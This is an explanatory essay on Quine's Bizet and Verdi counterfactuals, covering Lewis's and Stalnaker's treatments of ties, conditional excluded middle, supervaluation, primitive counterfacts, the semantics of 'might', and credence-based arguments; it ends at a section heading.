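# Quine's Bizet and Verdi example and the indeterminacy of counterfactuals

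## What is the Bizet and Verdi example, and what did Quine use it to show?

The Bizet and Verdi example is a pair of conditional sentences that the American philosopher and logician W. V. Quine published in his 1950 textbook *Methods of Logic*: "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" and "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French." Of the two composers, Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian, so both sentences concern a situation that never arose. Each seems as plausible as the other, and philosophers have since used the pair to test theories of what such sentences mean.

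### Why neither sentence wins

Changing one composer's nationality would be enough to make Bizet and Verdi compatriots. Either Bizet could have been Italian, like Verdi, or Verdi could have been French, like Bizet. Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots?*, observes that either outcome is closer to what actually happened than one in which both men are Nigerian, Australian or Sri Lankan. Those outcomes need two changes instead of one. So it is fairly safe to say that, had they been compatriots, the composers would have been either both French or both Italian, but it is harder to say which.

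Accepting both sentences is no way out, at least if each man keeps a single nationality. Suppose both are true. Then, had the two been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian and Verdi would have been French. But an Italian and a Frenchman are not compatriots, so it would follow that if they had been compatriots, they would not have been. That could hold only if a shared nationality were impossible for them, and it plainly was possible. (The step that joins the two endings under one "if" relies on a principle that logicians call agglomeration: if B would have been the case and C would have been the case, then B and C would have been the case together.)

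Shaffer explains the balance in terms of belief, starting from a test that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In this test, a person adds the if-clause to their beliefs, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether they now accept the then-clause. Shaffer adds that when two conditionals share an if-clause, the better one is the one whose then-clause fits into the person's other beliefs with less change. Making Bizet Dutch takes more change than making him Italian, so the Dutch version is worse. Making Bizet Italian and making Verdi French take about the same amount, so neither is better, which explains why people hesitate between them. Shaffer deliberately leaves open whether one of the sentences might still be true, because on this view our inability to choose is no reason to build vagueness into their meaning.

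The example is not perfectly symmetrical. Rieger (2017), in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, points out that the area near Parma where Verdi was born belonged in 1813 to the First French Empire, so one could argue that a French Verdi is a smaller departure from fact than an Italian Bizet. This matters little to the example's purpose. Rieger substitutes a coin that nobody tosses and whose fall nothing determines in advance. "If I had tossed it, it would have come up heads" and "If I had tossed it, it would have come up tails" are evenly matched.

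### Counterfactuals and the "if" of the truth table

Sentences like Quine's are counterfactual conditionals, or counterfactuals. They have the form "if A were (or had been) the case, C would be (or would have been) the case", which philosophers abbreviate as A > C. A is called the antecedent and C the consequent. Quine wrote "contrafactual" in some places and "subjunctive conditional" in others. The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who reasons that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. That person may be arguing that Jones did swallow arsenic. In Quine's example about the composers, however, the antecedent is known to be false.

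Elementary logic defines "if" by a truth table, which makes a conditional false when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, and true otherwise. Adams (1965) states this rule in *The Logic of Conditionals* but questions it. The rule does not work for counterfactuals, because it makes every counterfactual with a false antecedent true, whatever its consequent. It would be true that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, and also that Verdi would have been French, that both would have been Dutch, and that neither would have changed nationality.

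In *Methods of Logic*, Quine argued that no analysis of the counterfactual can be truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of the whole cannot depend only on the truth values of its parts. This is because ordinary speakers count some counterfactuals with a false antecedent and a false consequent as true, and others as false. Bennett (2014), who quotes Quine's passage in a philosophy forum post titled *Truth Functionality and Counterfactual Conditionals*, gives the example of a man called Chris who is in England. "If Chris were in Toronto, he would be in Canada" is true and "If Chris were in Toronto, he would be in Algeria" is not, although the parts of both are false. The parts of Quine's own pair are also all false, since Bizet was not Italian and Verdi was not French.

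The difference in the Toronto case comes from background knowledge of where Toronto is. Counterfactuals generally depend on background facts. Lewis (1981) says in *Ordering Semantics* that these facts carry over into the hypothetical situation unless something keeps them out. For example, whether I would find a penny if I looked for one depends on whether I have one. It is hard to say which facts carry over. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. We cannot keep every actual fact except that nobody struck the match, because we would then be keeping the fact that it did not light. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the antecedent,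 but he could not define cotenability without using more counterfactuals.

The compos

er example shows this difficulty in a simple form. The antecedent, that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, is compatible with Bizet's being French and with Verdi's being Italian, but not with both together. If we keep every fact that is compatible with the antecedent, we keep both, even though we have to give one up.

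Philosophers mostly discuss counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and an A-world is a possible world in which A is true. How close a world is to the actual world depends on their overall similarity, weighted by what matters in the context. When people consider what would happen if someone dropped a glass, they think of worlds much like this one in which the glass falls, and ignore worlds in which bubble wrap appears around it from nowhere. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. There is a tie when two or more A-worlds are equally close and no A-world is closer. Quine's pair looks like a tie, because the closest worlds in which both composers are French seem to be exactly as close as the closest worlds in which both are Italian.

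### Quine's scepticism

Quine introduces the pair on page 23 of the 1982 edition of *Methods of Logic*, where he doubts that anyone can give a "really coherent theory" of such conditionals, especially one that would have to choose between two sentences like these. His discussion does not involve possible worlds. He leaves the reasoning to the reader, but it is not hard to supply. A theory should give a verdict on each sentence and a reason for it, but any reason for preferring the first sentence is, with the names exchanged, a reason for preferring the second.

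Quine is also cautious about such conditionals in *Mathematical Logic*, where he allows that some subjunctive conditionals resist paraphrase into truth-functional logic. If any of these prove really useful, he writes, we may have to choose between their usefulness and the clarity of truth-functional language. Mathematics produces no such cases, and Quine recommends looking critically at any that seem to arise elsewhere.

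*Word and Object* (1960) goes further with a different pair of sentences, which Quine adapted from Goodman. The first is "If Caesar were in command, he would use the atom bomb." The second has the same antecedent, but in it Caesar would use catapults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the example in the Korean War and describes a conversation that suits each sentence. Someone talking about Caesar's brutality would naturally choose the sentence about the bomb, and someone talking about his taste in weapons might prefer the one about catapults.

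According to Quine, a subjunctive conditional involves a kind of play-acting, in which we pretend to believe the antecedent and see how convincing we then find the consequent. A listener can only guess which features of the real world carry over into the pretence, from a sympathetic sense of what the speaker is trying to get across. Quine thought this tolerable in conversation but not in a strict scientific language, and concluded, in a passage Rieger quotes, that the subjunctive conditional "has no place in an austere canonical notation for science".

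The ban had a large exception for words like "fragile" and "soluble", which scientists can hardly do without. To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if someone struck it. Quine accepted such words because he took each disposition to be a physical state or mechanism of the object, such as its molecular structure. The conditional serves as a stand-in until scientists have described that structure. Caesar and the two composers have no comparable structure to settle what they would have done or been. Rieger cautions that although Quine could expect science to replace each dispositional term in time, there may never be a time when it has replaced them all, since research always introduces new ones. Counterfactuals therefore remain in use as aids to inquiry, but have no place in the finished theory.

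### Context and ties

Quine's two pairs of counterfactuals illustrate different problems. In the Caesar pair, which sentence is right depends on the speaker's purpose. If the conversation is about how ruthless Caesar would be with a modern arsenal, we hold his character fixed, give him modern weapons, and accept the sentence about the bomb. If it is about his habits as a commander, the sentence about catapults may be right instead. A listener who does not know the purpose cannot tell what the speaker means, but learning the purpose settles the matter. Many unobjectionable sentences depend on context in this way. "Everyone is here," for example, is true or false only once we know which group the speaker has in mind.

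In the Bizet and Verdi case, knowing everything about the speakers' purpose may still not settle which composer's nationality to change. Two historians of opera might wonder in a general way how things would have gone if the greatest French and Italian opera composers of the age had shared a country. They agree about the facts and about why they are asking, but neither has any reason to change one composer's nationality rather than the other's. A more specific purpose could settle the choice. If the historians were discussing what an Italian upbringing would have done for Bizet, they would keep Verdi Italian. But speakers need not have a purpose that specific.

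This difference affects how much the Bizet and Verdi pair can prove. Robert Stalnaker, who developed one of the two leading theories of counterfactuals, gave a reply to sceptics that works well for the Caesar example. As Rieger reports it, Stalnaker pointed out that a sentence with no fixed truth conditions of its own can still express a proposition that has them, because the context determines which proposition the speaker has put forward. This reply is not enough for the Bizet and Verdi pair, because the context may fail to determine a proposition.

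### Rieger's defence of Quine

Few philosophers now share Quine's pessimism. Stalnaker and David Lewis, whose theories of counterfactuals are the two leading ones, both hold that counterfactuals are often vague but that many are still true or false. Rieger calls this position modest realism and thinks it concedes more than its defenders admit.

Much of Rieger's case comes from Lewis's own account of closeness. Lewis wrote that overall similarity depends on the relative importance we give to different respects of comparison, which can vary between people and occasions, and can even be indeterminate for one person on one occasion. He compared this to asking whether Seattle is more like San Francisco or Los Angeles, which depends on how much one cares about climate, architecture or politics. Rieger remarks that possible worlds are bigger and more complicated than cities, so the problem is likely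 to be worse for them. Lewis later proposed a ranking of what counts towards closeness, but he derived it from the counterfactuals that people already accept. Rieger thinks this ranking describes a human concept, comparable to guilt or envy, and gives no reason to think that our judgments track facts independent of us.

Lewis and Stalnaker can reply that vagueness in some counterfactuals leaves many others unaffected. Lewis held that the weights given to different similarities are at least roughly fixed. A counterfactual is determinately true if it is true on every weighting that context and normal usage permit, as a great many seem to be. No reasonable weighting makes the dry match fail to light. Even Quine's example supports some determinate verdicts, since only an odd weighting would make both composers Dutch. Lewis also conceded that some counterfactuals are too vague for serious discourse.

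Rieger answers that this defence needs broad agreement about which counterfactuals are true, and that there is less agreement than one would expect. In one of his examples, a friend offers you good odds against heads on the toss of an indeterministic coin, you decline, and the coin comes up heads. Would you have won if you had bet? It is natural to say yes, because the bet could not have affected the coin. It is also natural to say that you might have lost, because the toss would have been a fresh event with an open outcome. Rieger sees no way to settle the dispute. He adds that even complete agreement might reflect only a shared confusion.

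Rieger also rejects the idea that counterfactuals depend on context in the same harmless way as other scientific language. Stalnaker had observed that scientists, too, use words like "all" and "every" with a range that varies with context. Rieger answers that scientists can usually restate such a claim with the range made explicit, but that the list of things to hold fixed in a counterfactual can be so complicated that no general restatement is available.

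I think the reply withstands this objection, at least as an answer to the doubt Quine expressed in 1950. The disputed bet is on an indeterministic coin, and disagreement about it does not show that people disagree about dry matches. A coherent theory can also leave some sentences unsettled, as a theory of colour words can allow that some shades lie between blue and green. Rieger's objection is stronger against using counterfactuals to describe a world independent of human interests, though even there he claims only that modest realism faces considerable obstacles. Lewis and Stalnaker both accept that neither of Quine's sentences about the composers is true, but they disagree about whether the sentences are therefore false.

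## How do Lewis and Stalnaker deal with the tie?

Lewis and Stalnaker both explain counterfactuals by looking at the closest worlds where the antecedent is true, but they disagree about what to do when several worlds are equally close. The options are clearest in Lewis's 1973 paper "Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility" (reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*), where he tests three rules on Quine's composers.

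Let A be "Bizet and Verdi are compatriots", F "both are French" and I "both are Italian". Quine's sentences become A > I and A > F, because if the two men are compatriots and one is Italian, so is the other. Lewis sets dual citizenship aside as a needless departure from fact. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that there is one closest world where both are French (the French world) and one closest world where both are Italian (the Italian world), and that no other A-world is as close as these two.

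### One closest world

Stalnaker's 1968 rule uses a selection function. For each world and each possible antecedent, the function picks one world where the antecedent is true, intuitively the one most similar to the starting world. The conditional A > C is true if C is true in the world it picks.

The rule assumes that there are never any ties, which Lewis finds thoroughly implausible. Differences in similarity would have to be so fine that no two of the infinitely many candidate worlds ever tied. Some fact might favour one composer's world. For all Lewis knows, Verdi nearly settled in France and Bizet never came close to settling in Italy. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz make a similar point in *Illusions of Commutativity*, where they say that Bizet's parents might have seriously considered moving to Italy before he was born. But we cannot count on finding such a fact in every case.

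If nothing breaks the tie, no world is *the* closest A-world. Lewis words Stalnaker's rule so that A > C is true if C holds at the closest A-world, "if there is one". When there is none, A > C is true whatever C is. So it is true that the composers would have been French, that they would have been Italian, and even that they would have been Ukrainian.

This last result depends on Lewis's wording. Stalnaker's selection function always picks a world when the antecedent is possible, so it would pick either the French world or the Italian one, but nothing seems to justify either choice.

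### Every closest world

Lewis revises the rule so that A > C is true if and only if C holds at every closest A-world. Both of Quine's sentences are then false, A > F because F fails in the Italian world and A > I because I fails in the French world. A > not-F and A > not-I are also false, since not-F and not-I each fail in one of the two worlds. But A > (F or I) is true, because the composers are either both French or both Italian in each of the closest worlds.

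Lewis thinks these results are reasonable but admits that they sound odd in English. If someone says "It is not true that they would have been French", we tend to take this to mean "They would not have been French", which is also false on this rule.

### Choosing among the tied worlds

Lewis also describes a compromise, which he calls Analysis 1½. It uses Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation, which philosophers often apply to vague words. For example, we can draw the line between bald and not bald in many acceptable places. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw it, but whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw it, so "He is bald" is indeterminate. "He is bald or he is not" is still true of him, because it is true wherever we draw the line.

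To apply this to a tie, we choose each tied world in turn and see which counterfactuals are true on that choice. A sentence is true if it is true on every choice, false if it is false on every choice, and otherwise indeterminate. A > I is true if we choose the Italian world and false if we choose the French one, and the reverse holds for A > F, so both sentences are indeterminate.

| Sentence | One closest world, as Lewis words the rule | Every closest world | Supervaluation |
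|---|---|---|---|
| A > F | true | false | indeterminate |
| A > not-F | true | false | indeterminate |
| A > I | true | false | indeterminate |
| A > not-I | true | false | indeterminate |
| A > (F or I) | true | true | true |
| A > (F and I) | true | false | false |
| (A > F) or (A > not-F) | true | false | true |

As Lewis points out, a counterfactual is true under supervaluation exactly when it is true under the every-world rule. The two approaches, shown in the last two columns, differ over which of the remaining counterfactuals are false and over compound sentences like the one in the last row.

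### Conditional excluded middle

The last row is an instance of conditional excluded middle, or CEM, the principle that either A > C or A > not-C is true, whatever A and C are. It follows from the assumption that there is always exactly one closest A-world. A possible world is complete, so C is either true or false in that world. If it is true, so is A > C. If it is false, not-C is true there, and so is A > not-C. (When A is impossible, both conditionals count as true by default.)

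This argument fails under the every-world rule when two worlds tie. F is true in one world and false in the other, so neither A > F nor A > not-F is true. Under supervaluation, CEM still holds, because each choice selects a single world and the argument works for that world. On every choice, one side of the "or" is true, but which side varies, so the whole sentence is true even though neither side is true on every choice.

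The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* lists a principle equivalent to CEM, which lets us infer "either A > B or A > C" from A > (B or C). Everyone agrees that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been either both French or both Italian. Stalnaker concludes that either they would both have been French or they would both have been Italian. Lewis rejects this inference because the composers are both French in some of the closest worlds and both Italian in others.

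Lewis also doubts the argument for CEM's assumption that there is at least one closest world. If I am actually under seven feet tall, then for any world where I am over seven feet, there may be a closer one where I exceed seven feet by half as much, and so no closest one. In *Ordering Supervaluationism, Counterpart Theory, and Ersatz Fundamentality*, Swanson offers a way to keep CEM even without a closest world, by ranking the possible choices of world from worse to better and counting a sentence true if every choice from some point in the ranking onwards makes it true.

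### Stalnaker's defence

Stalnaker adopted the supervaluation answer in his 1981 defence of CEM. According to Shaffer, he admitted there that a selection function that always picks a unique world is an idealisation. Our use of counterfactuals settles only some of its choices. Stalnaker therefore considers every way of filling in the rest, and treats a counterfactual as indeterminate if its truth value varies between them.

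Some ways of completing the selection function pick the French world and others pick the Italian world, but none picks a world where both men are Ukrainian, so "They would have been Ukrainian" is false.

According to Shaffer, Stalnaker also argued that calling both of Quine's sentences indeterminate fits "unreflective linguistic intuition" better than calling both false. This is rather weak evidence by itself. People do hesitate over the two sentences, but that might be because neither is true or false, or because they do not know which one is true.

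### Is the balance only in what we accept?

Shaffer's own explanation of the hesitation does not appeal to indeterminacy. On this explanation, we hesitate because the two sentences call for about equal changes in our beliefs. Shaffer relies on comparing the sentences because neither clearly passes a strict version of the Ramsey test, on which accepting the antecedent must require us to accept the consequent. Believing that the composers were compatriots permits us to conclude that Bizet was Italian or that Verdi was French, but requires neither conclusion.

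The balance concerns only what we have reason to accept, so Shaffer concludes that Quine's example shows neither that worlds can tie nor whether CEM is valid.

This seems right, since being unable to choose between two sentences does not prove that neither is true. But it does not explain what would make one of them true. For the composers, we can imagine an undiscovered fact that would do so, such as a plan by Bizet's parents to move. The question is harder when there is no such fact.

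### A hundred coins that nobody flips

Todd and colleagues describe such a case. There are a hundred fair coins, all exactly alike. Nobody ever flips them, and nothing determines in advance how any of them would fall. The question is what would have happened if someone had flipped them all.

According to CEM, either the first coin would have landed heads or it would have landed tails, and the same goes for each of the others. Together, these results form one sequence of a hundred, out of about 10^30 possible sequences. Unless all the coins would have landed the same way, which we have no reason to believe, at least one would have landed heads and at least one tails. But the coins are exactly alike, and nothing else in the world seems to account for the difference.

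CEM thus seems to require primitive counterfacts. A counterfact is a fact about what would have happened, and it is primitive if nothing else makes it so. Todd and colleagues find these hard to accept. If there were such facts, current physics would be radically incomplete, because it does not include any facts about how unflipped coins would have landed. It is also hard to see how anyone could discover them, since no ordinary information bears on them. And they conflict with the view, associated with David Hume, that facts about what is possible or necessary depend on facts about what actually happens.

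The every-world rule avoids the problem. It makes "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" both false for each coin, so there is no difference between the coins to explain.

Real coins may not be like this, but Todd and colleagues suggest a possible physical example. Suppose a photon never reaches a particular pane of glass. Under quantum mechanics, nothing seems able to settle whether the glass would have reflected it. This is disputable, because under one interpretation, Bohmian mechanics, a hidden variable settles such outcomes.

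### Can CEM do without primitive counterfacts?

Todd and colleagues consider several ways to keep CEM without primitive counterfacts. One is that a logical principle needs to hold only at the "points of evaluation" in a formal theory, which can contain counterfacts even if the world does not. This leaves open when an actual utterance is true. Stalnaker answers that an utterance is true if it is true at every point compatible with the situation in which someone makes it. Another approach is to stop requiring truth conditions and explain only how people reason with counterfactuals. One could also accept primitive counterfacts but hold that it is indeterminate what they are.

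Todd and colleagues object that anyone who takes one of these routes still talks as if there were primitive counterfacts. Their argument uses two counterfactuals. H is "If the coins had been flipped, the second would have landed heads", and T is the same sentence with "tails" instead of "heads".

1. Either H or T.
2. So either "H" is true or "T" is true.
3. If "H" is true, there is a primitive counterfact, because nothing else could make it true. The same goes for "T".
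4. So there are primitive counterfacts.

A supporter of supervaluation can reply that "true" is ambiguous here. If it means "true on every choice", step 2 does not follow, because H is true on some choices and T on others. If calling "H" true adds nothing to H, step 2 is fine but step 3 is doubtful. On a choice that makes the coin land heads, H holds because of the choice and requires no further fact about the coin.

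Todd and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that the argument works just as well without the word "true", so questioning that word is not enough. The supporter of supervaluation must also deny that if H, there is a primitive counterfact.

I think this denial is defensible, because the same issue comes up with baldness. If men are lined up from no hair to a full head of it, supervaluation makes it true that there is a last bald man in the line, because there is one wherever we draw the boundary. Yet few who use the method would infer that a hidden fact fixes the boundary. If they can resist that inference, they can also resist the one about the coins.

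The comparison may not persuade everyone, because where to draw the line for baldness is plainly a question about how to use a word, whereas how a coin would have landed sounds like a question about the coin. Todd and colleagues call Stalnaker's proposal the best way to defend CEM, but they still object that it requires him to reject the argument from CEM to primitive counterfacts as invalid, when the argument looks valid.

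### Goodman accepts the consequences

Jeremy Goodman (not Nelson Goodman, who gave the example of the unstruck match) keeps CEM and accepts that it has large consequences for metaphysics. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* (Goodman 2016) starts from an example that Max Black published in 1952, in which two exactly similar iron spheres orbit each other in otherwise empty space. We can call them Castor and Pollux, though nothing in the example settles which is which.

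Suppose one sphere had been heavier than the other. By CEM, either Castor would have been the heavier one or it would not, in which case Pollux would have been. They could not both have been the heavier one, so exactly one sphere has the property of being the one that would have been heavier. We can describe this property without naming either sphere, which makes it a qualitative property. The spheres are therefore not exactly alike after all.

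Philosophers generally take Black's example to refute the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that no two things share all their qualitative properties. Goodman concludes that it doesn't, and that CEM gives us strong reason to accept the principle. He also concludes that physicalism is false, roughly the view that, in worlds like ours, a thing's physical properties fix all its qualitative ones. His reason is that the spheres share every physical property, yet only one of them would have been the heavier.

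Goodman agrees that it may be indeterminate which sphere has the extra property, and he compares the case to borderline baldness. But he does not think this saves physicalism, because it is still determinate that exactly one of them has it. Similarly, if someone claims that exactly one of two physically identical collections of particles makes up a chair, they have given up physicalism about chairs, even if they add that it is indeterminate which one does.

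A follower of Stalnaker could answer that the difference comes from how we complete the selection function. Each completion favours one of the spheres, so the supposed property involves a particular sphere and is not really qualitative. Goodman considers a proposal of this kind and replies that the spheres might be things that do not actually exist, in which case what we mean by "would" could not be about them in particular. His reply assumes that if a relation is not actually about some individual, it could not have been about that individual. Someone who rejects that assumption can keep CEM without accepting his conclusions.

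Goodman supports CEM partly with evidence from how people talk about counterfactuals, and partly by attacking Lewis's alternative. Modern physics seems to leave a tiny chance that a dropped glass will do something bizarre instead of falling. If a world where that happens is among the closest, then on Lewis's account it is false that the glass would have fallen if dropped. Goodman thinks almost all ordinary counterfactuals would be false for the same reason.

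This is a serious problem for Lewis, and supervaluation does not remove it. If the bizarre worlds tie with the ordinary ones, supervaluation makes "The glass would have fallen" indeterminate instead of false, so it is still not true. To make it true, Lewis and Stalnaker both need a standard of closeness that puts the bizarre worlds further away.

Goodman's argument does not depend on the composers. He allows that CEM might hold only where the consequent has a definite chance given the antecedent, as with a coin. There may be no definite chance that Bizet and Verdi would have been Italian, given that they were compatriots, so someone who accepts only this restricted CEM can agree that Quine's example is an exception to the general principle. But the restricted principle still applies to the spheres if we put a radioactive particle in each and ask which would have decayed if exactly one had.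 Each has a chance of one half, so the principle implies a difference between them.

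## Does the word "might" show that conditional excluded middle is false?

People who hesitate over Quine's two sentences usually accept two weaker ones, that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian, and that if they had been compatriots, he might not have been. Lewis used sentences like these in his best-known argument against CEM. The argument also needs a premise about how "might" is related to "would", and most of the dispute concerns that premise.

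### From "might" to "would"

The premise is duality, the principle that "if A, might C" is equivalent to the denial of A > not-C. Hannikainen (2011), in *Might-counterfactuals and the principle of conditional excluded middle*, shows its appeal with a football example. Suppose someone claims that Real Madrid might have won the league if Lionel Messi had played for them. The natural reply for someone who disagrees is that they would not have won even with Messi.

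Duality also fits Lewis's every-world rule. If "would" requires C to hold in every closest A-world, "might" requires it to hold in at least one. The Italian world then makes it true that Bizet might have been Italian, and the French world makes it true that he might not have been.

But duality and CEM do not go together. Let A again be "Bizet and Verdi are compatriots" and I "both are Italian".

1. If A, it might have been that I. (Most people grant this.)
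2. So it is not the case that A > not-I. (Duality)
3. Either A > I or A > not-I. (CEM)
4. So A > I. (From 2 and 3)

The same steps work for any A and C, so "might" would always entail "would". Nobody disputes that "would" entails "might", at least when A is possible, so the two kinds of counterfactual would be equivalent. Philosophers call this result the collapse. In the composers' case, Bizet might also not have been Italian, so the same reasoning gives A > not-I, which contradicts step 2.

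Lewis thought the "might" sentences were plainly true and did not entail the "would" sentences. He also saw no other natural account of what they mean, so he gave up CEM. Mandelkern's impression in *Talking about worlds* is that duality has tended to win favor, especially among linguists. Many of them follow Angelika Kratzer's theory, in which an if-clause limits the worlds that a word like "must" or "might" ranges over. If the then-clause has no such word, Kratzer supplies a silent "must". Since "must" and "might" are related in the way duality requires, duality follows from the theory.

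### Other readings of "might"

Stalnaker keeps CEM and rejects duality. When we say "It might be raining", we usually mean that nothing we know rules out rain, which is called epistemic possibility. Stalnaker thinks that "might" generally has this sense in counterfactuals too, and that it applies to the whole conditional. "If we had invited John, he might have come" then means "It might be that if we had invited John, he would have come." That can be true even if John would in fact have stayed at home, so step 2 of the collapse proof fails.

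Defenders of this reading have to explain why "It would have landed heads, but it might have landed tails" sounds contradictory. Stalnaker's followers compare it with "It's raining and it might not be raining." Both halves of that sentence could be true, but nobody can properly assert them together, because speakers who assert that it is raining present themselves as knowing it, and the second half implies that they don't.

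Santorio, in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics*, replies that the clash remains when nobody asserts anything. He asks us to suppose that Frida failed an exam if Maria passed, and that Frida might have passed if Maria did. This still sounds inconsistent, even though we can suppose things without presenting ourselves as knowing them. Santorio also points out that the collapse needs only the weaker principle that "if A, might C" and A > not-C cannot both be true. He keeps both this principle and CEM by replacing classical logical consequence with a notion based on how information grows, which blocks the proof.

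Lewis had a different objection to Stalnaker. Suppose I have no penny in my pocket but do not know this. "If I had looked in my pocket, I might have found a penny" seems false, yet for all I know, I would have found one. Keith DeRose, who holds that "might" is always epistemic, has a stricter condition that helps answer this objection. As Hannikainen reports it, the "might" sentence is true only if nobody in the relevant community knows that A > not-C and they have no relevant way to find out. I could find out by checking my pocket, so the penny sentence can be false.

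Applying "might" to the whole conditional also raises a grammatical problem. Mandelkern imagines hearing a crash and saying that if John has broken a vase, Sue will be furious but Mark might be happy. On that reading, the speaker would be no more sure of Sue's fury than of Mark's happiness. Splitting the sentence into two conditionals would avoid this, but Mandelkern gives an example where splitting fails. Someone says of a planned lawsuit that if it went ahead, most of the plaintiffs would win or might get a settlement. If a third would win and another third might settle, neither outcome covers most of the plaintiffs, so the sentence cannot be divided into one claim about winning and another about settling.

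Jonathan Bennett instead puts "might" inside the consequent, so that the sentence about John means "If we had invited John, it might be that he would have come." This avoids the grammatical problem, but an ordinary epistemic "might" in that position creates another. Suppose a coin will land heads, though we do not know it. On Stalnaker's theory, the closest world where it lands heads is then the actual world, where our evidence leaves open that it will land tails. So "If the coin lands heads, it might land tails" is true, which is absurd. Mandelkern avoids this by letting "would" pick out one closest world while "might" ranges over every world that, given the evidence, could be the closest. This version validates CEM but not duality.

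### A coin with nothing left to know

Suppose again that nobody flips a fair coin and that nothing determines how it would have landed. Suppose also that we know every relevant fact about the coin and the laws of nature. It still seems true that the coin might have landed heads. DeRose's condition gives this result, since nobody knows or can find out that it would have landed tails. But the sentence seems to be about the coin, not about what anyone knows. Hannikainen raises this objection to epistemic readings generally, and holds that there are objective facts about what might have happened and that these facts are compatible with CEM.

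The complaint is strongest if there are primitive counterfacts. Someone who knew them all might know that a perfectly fair coin would have landed heads, and could then truly say "It's not the case that it might have landed tails."

Supporters of supervaluation can avoid this by saying that "might" sometimes expresses what remains open even given all the facts. On this view, the coin might have landed heads because at least one permitted choice of world makes "It would have landed heads" true. This preserves part of duality, because "It might have landed heads" still implies that it is not *determinately* true that the coin would have landed tails. The same account works for Bizet and Verdi.

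Another option is to understand "might" in terms of chance. Lewis later allowed a second reading, on which "if A, might C" means roughly that if A had been true, there would have been some chance of C. This reading is compatible with CEM, because a flip would have given the coin a chance of landing heads even if it would have landed tails. The reading is less natural for Bizet and Verdi, since it is hard to say what process would have given them a chance of being Italian. "Might" may also have several uses. Stalnaker allowed for this when he said that "John might have come to the party" can mean that it was within John's power to come.

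### "No student would have passed"

Supporters of CEM also have positive evidence, some of it from Lewis. He conceded that it sounds like a contradiction to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian if he and Verdi had been compatriots and that he would not have been. Such double denials are rather artificial, so later writers have looked for more ordinary sentences. Cariani and Goldstein's *Conditional Heresies* compares "I doubt that if you had slept in, you would have passed" with "I believe that if you had slept in, you would have failed." These sound equivalent. If both conditionals could be false, it should be possible to doubt the first without believing the second.

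The best-known evidence uses "no" and "every". James Higginbotham noticed the pattern in 1986, and Robert Williams used this pair in a 2010 defence of CEM:

- No student would have passed if they had goofed off.
- Every student would have failed if they had goofed off.

If failing is just not passing, these also sound equivalent. The sentence with "no" means that it is false of each student that they would have passed if they had goofed off. To reach the sentence with "every", we must infer that each student would have failed if they had goofed off, and CEM allows this inference.

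Duality lets us infer only the weaker claim "Every student *might* have failed if they had goofed off". Mandelkern illustrates the difference with a teacher who promises to flip a coin for each student who goofs off, passing them on heads and failing them on tails. If we don't know what happened, we know that everyone might have failed if they goofed off, but not that no one passed if they goofed off.

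### What are the odds?

A further argument uses credences. Suppose a fair coin was never flipped. Most people give a credence of 1/2 to "If Mark had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads", and the same to the "tails" version. The two cannot both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the coin favours heads by two to one, the credences become 2/3 and 1/3, which also add up to 1. CEM explains both sums. On Lewis's rule, both sentences are false, and anyone who knows that the coin is fair should give each of them a credence of 0.

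Santorio gives a more general version for indicative conditionals, such as "If Maria flipped the coin, it came up tails". It assumes that the probability of a conditional equals the probability of its consequent given its antecedent, written P(C | A).

1. P(C | A) + P(not-C | A) = 1.
2. So P(A > C) + P(A > not-C) = 1.
3. A > C and A > not-C cannot both be true, so the probability of both together is 0.
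4. So the probability that at least one is true is 1.

The assumption cannot hold for every conditional, because a series of proofs beginning with Lewis's in 1976 shows that it would have absurd consequences. Santorio needs it only for simple conditionals in ordinary contexts. Even there, the argument shows only that instances of CEM have probability 1, not that CEM is a law of logic.

Mandelkern also uses credences to argue against duality. Jack says that if Mark had flipped the fair coin, it would have landed heads. Sue says that it might have landed tails. According to Mandelkern, most people give Jack's statement a probability of about 0.5 and Sue's a probability near 1. By duality, each statement is the denial of the other, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to about 1.5. Even if we assume only that the two statements cannot both be true, the total should be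 no more than 1, unless we revise the logic as Santorio does.

A defender of duality could reply that people are judging a different sentence, "If Mark had flipped the coin, there would have been a 0.5 chance of heads." Mandelkern answers that the question was how likely it is that what Jack said is true. He also compares the fair coin with one that has tails on both sides. For that coin, our credence in Jack's statement should clearly be 0, but the fair coin seems quite different.

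This is strong evidence against duality, and without duality or something like it, "might" does not refute CEM. But credences also raise a problem for Stalnaker. If "It would have landed heads" is indeterminate, we know that it isn't true, so it is unclear why we should give it a credence of one half. Mandelkern notes that the judgements fit more easily with John Hawthorne's view that one of the two conditionals is true but we cannot know which. That view brings back the hidden facts about unflipped coins that supervaluation is supposed to avoid. A follower of Stalnaker could perhaps treat credence as the share of permitted choices on which a sentence is true, but would then have to explain why that share should guide belief.

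Credences don't require a single selected world either. Willer (2024), in *Credences for strict conditionals*, keeps the idea that a conditional covers all the relevant worlds but distinguishes failing to accept a conditional from rejecting it. For example, we can't accept "If the die came up even, it came up two," because the die may have come up four or six, but we should not reject it either. Willer measures our credence by how likely we are to accept the conditional once we have more information, which gives 1/3 in this case. He uses the same idea to explain why CEM is appealing.

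### A conflict with "or"

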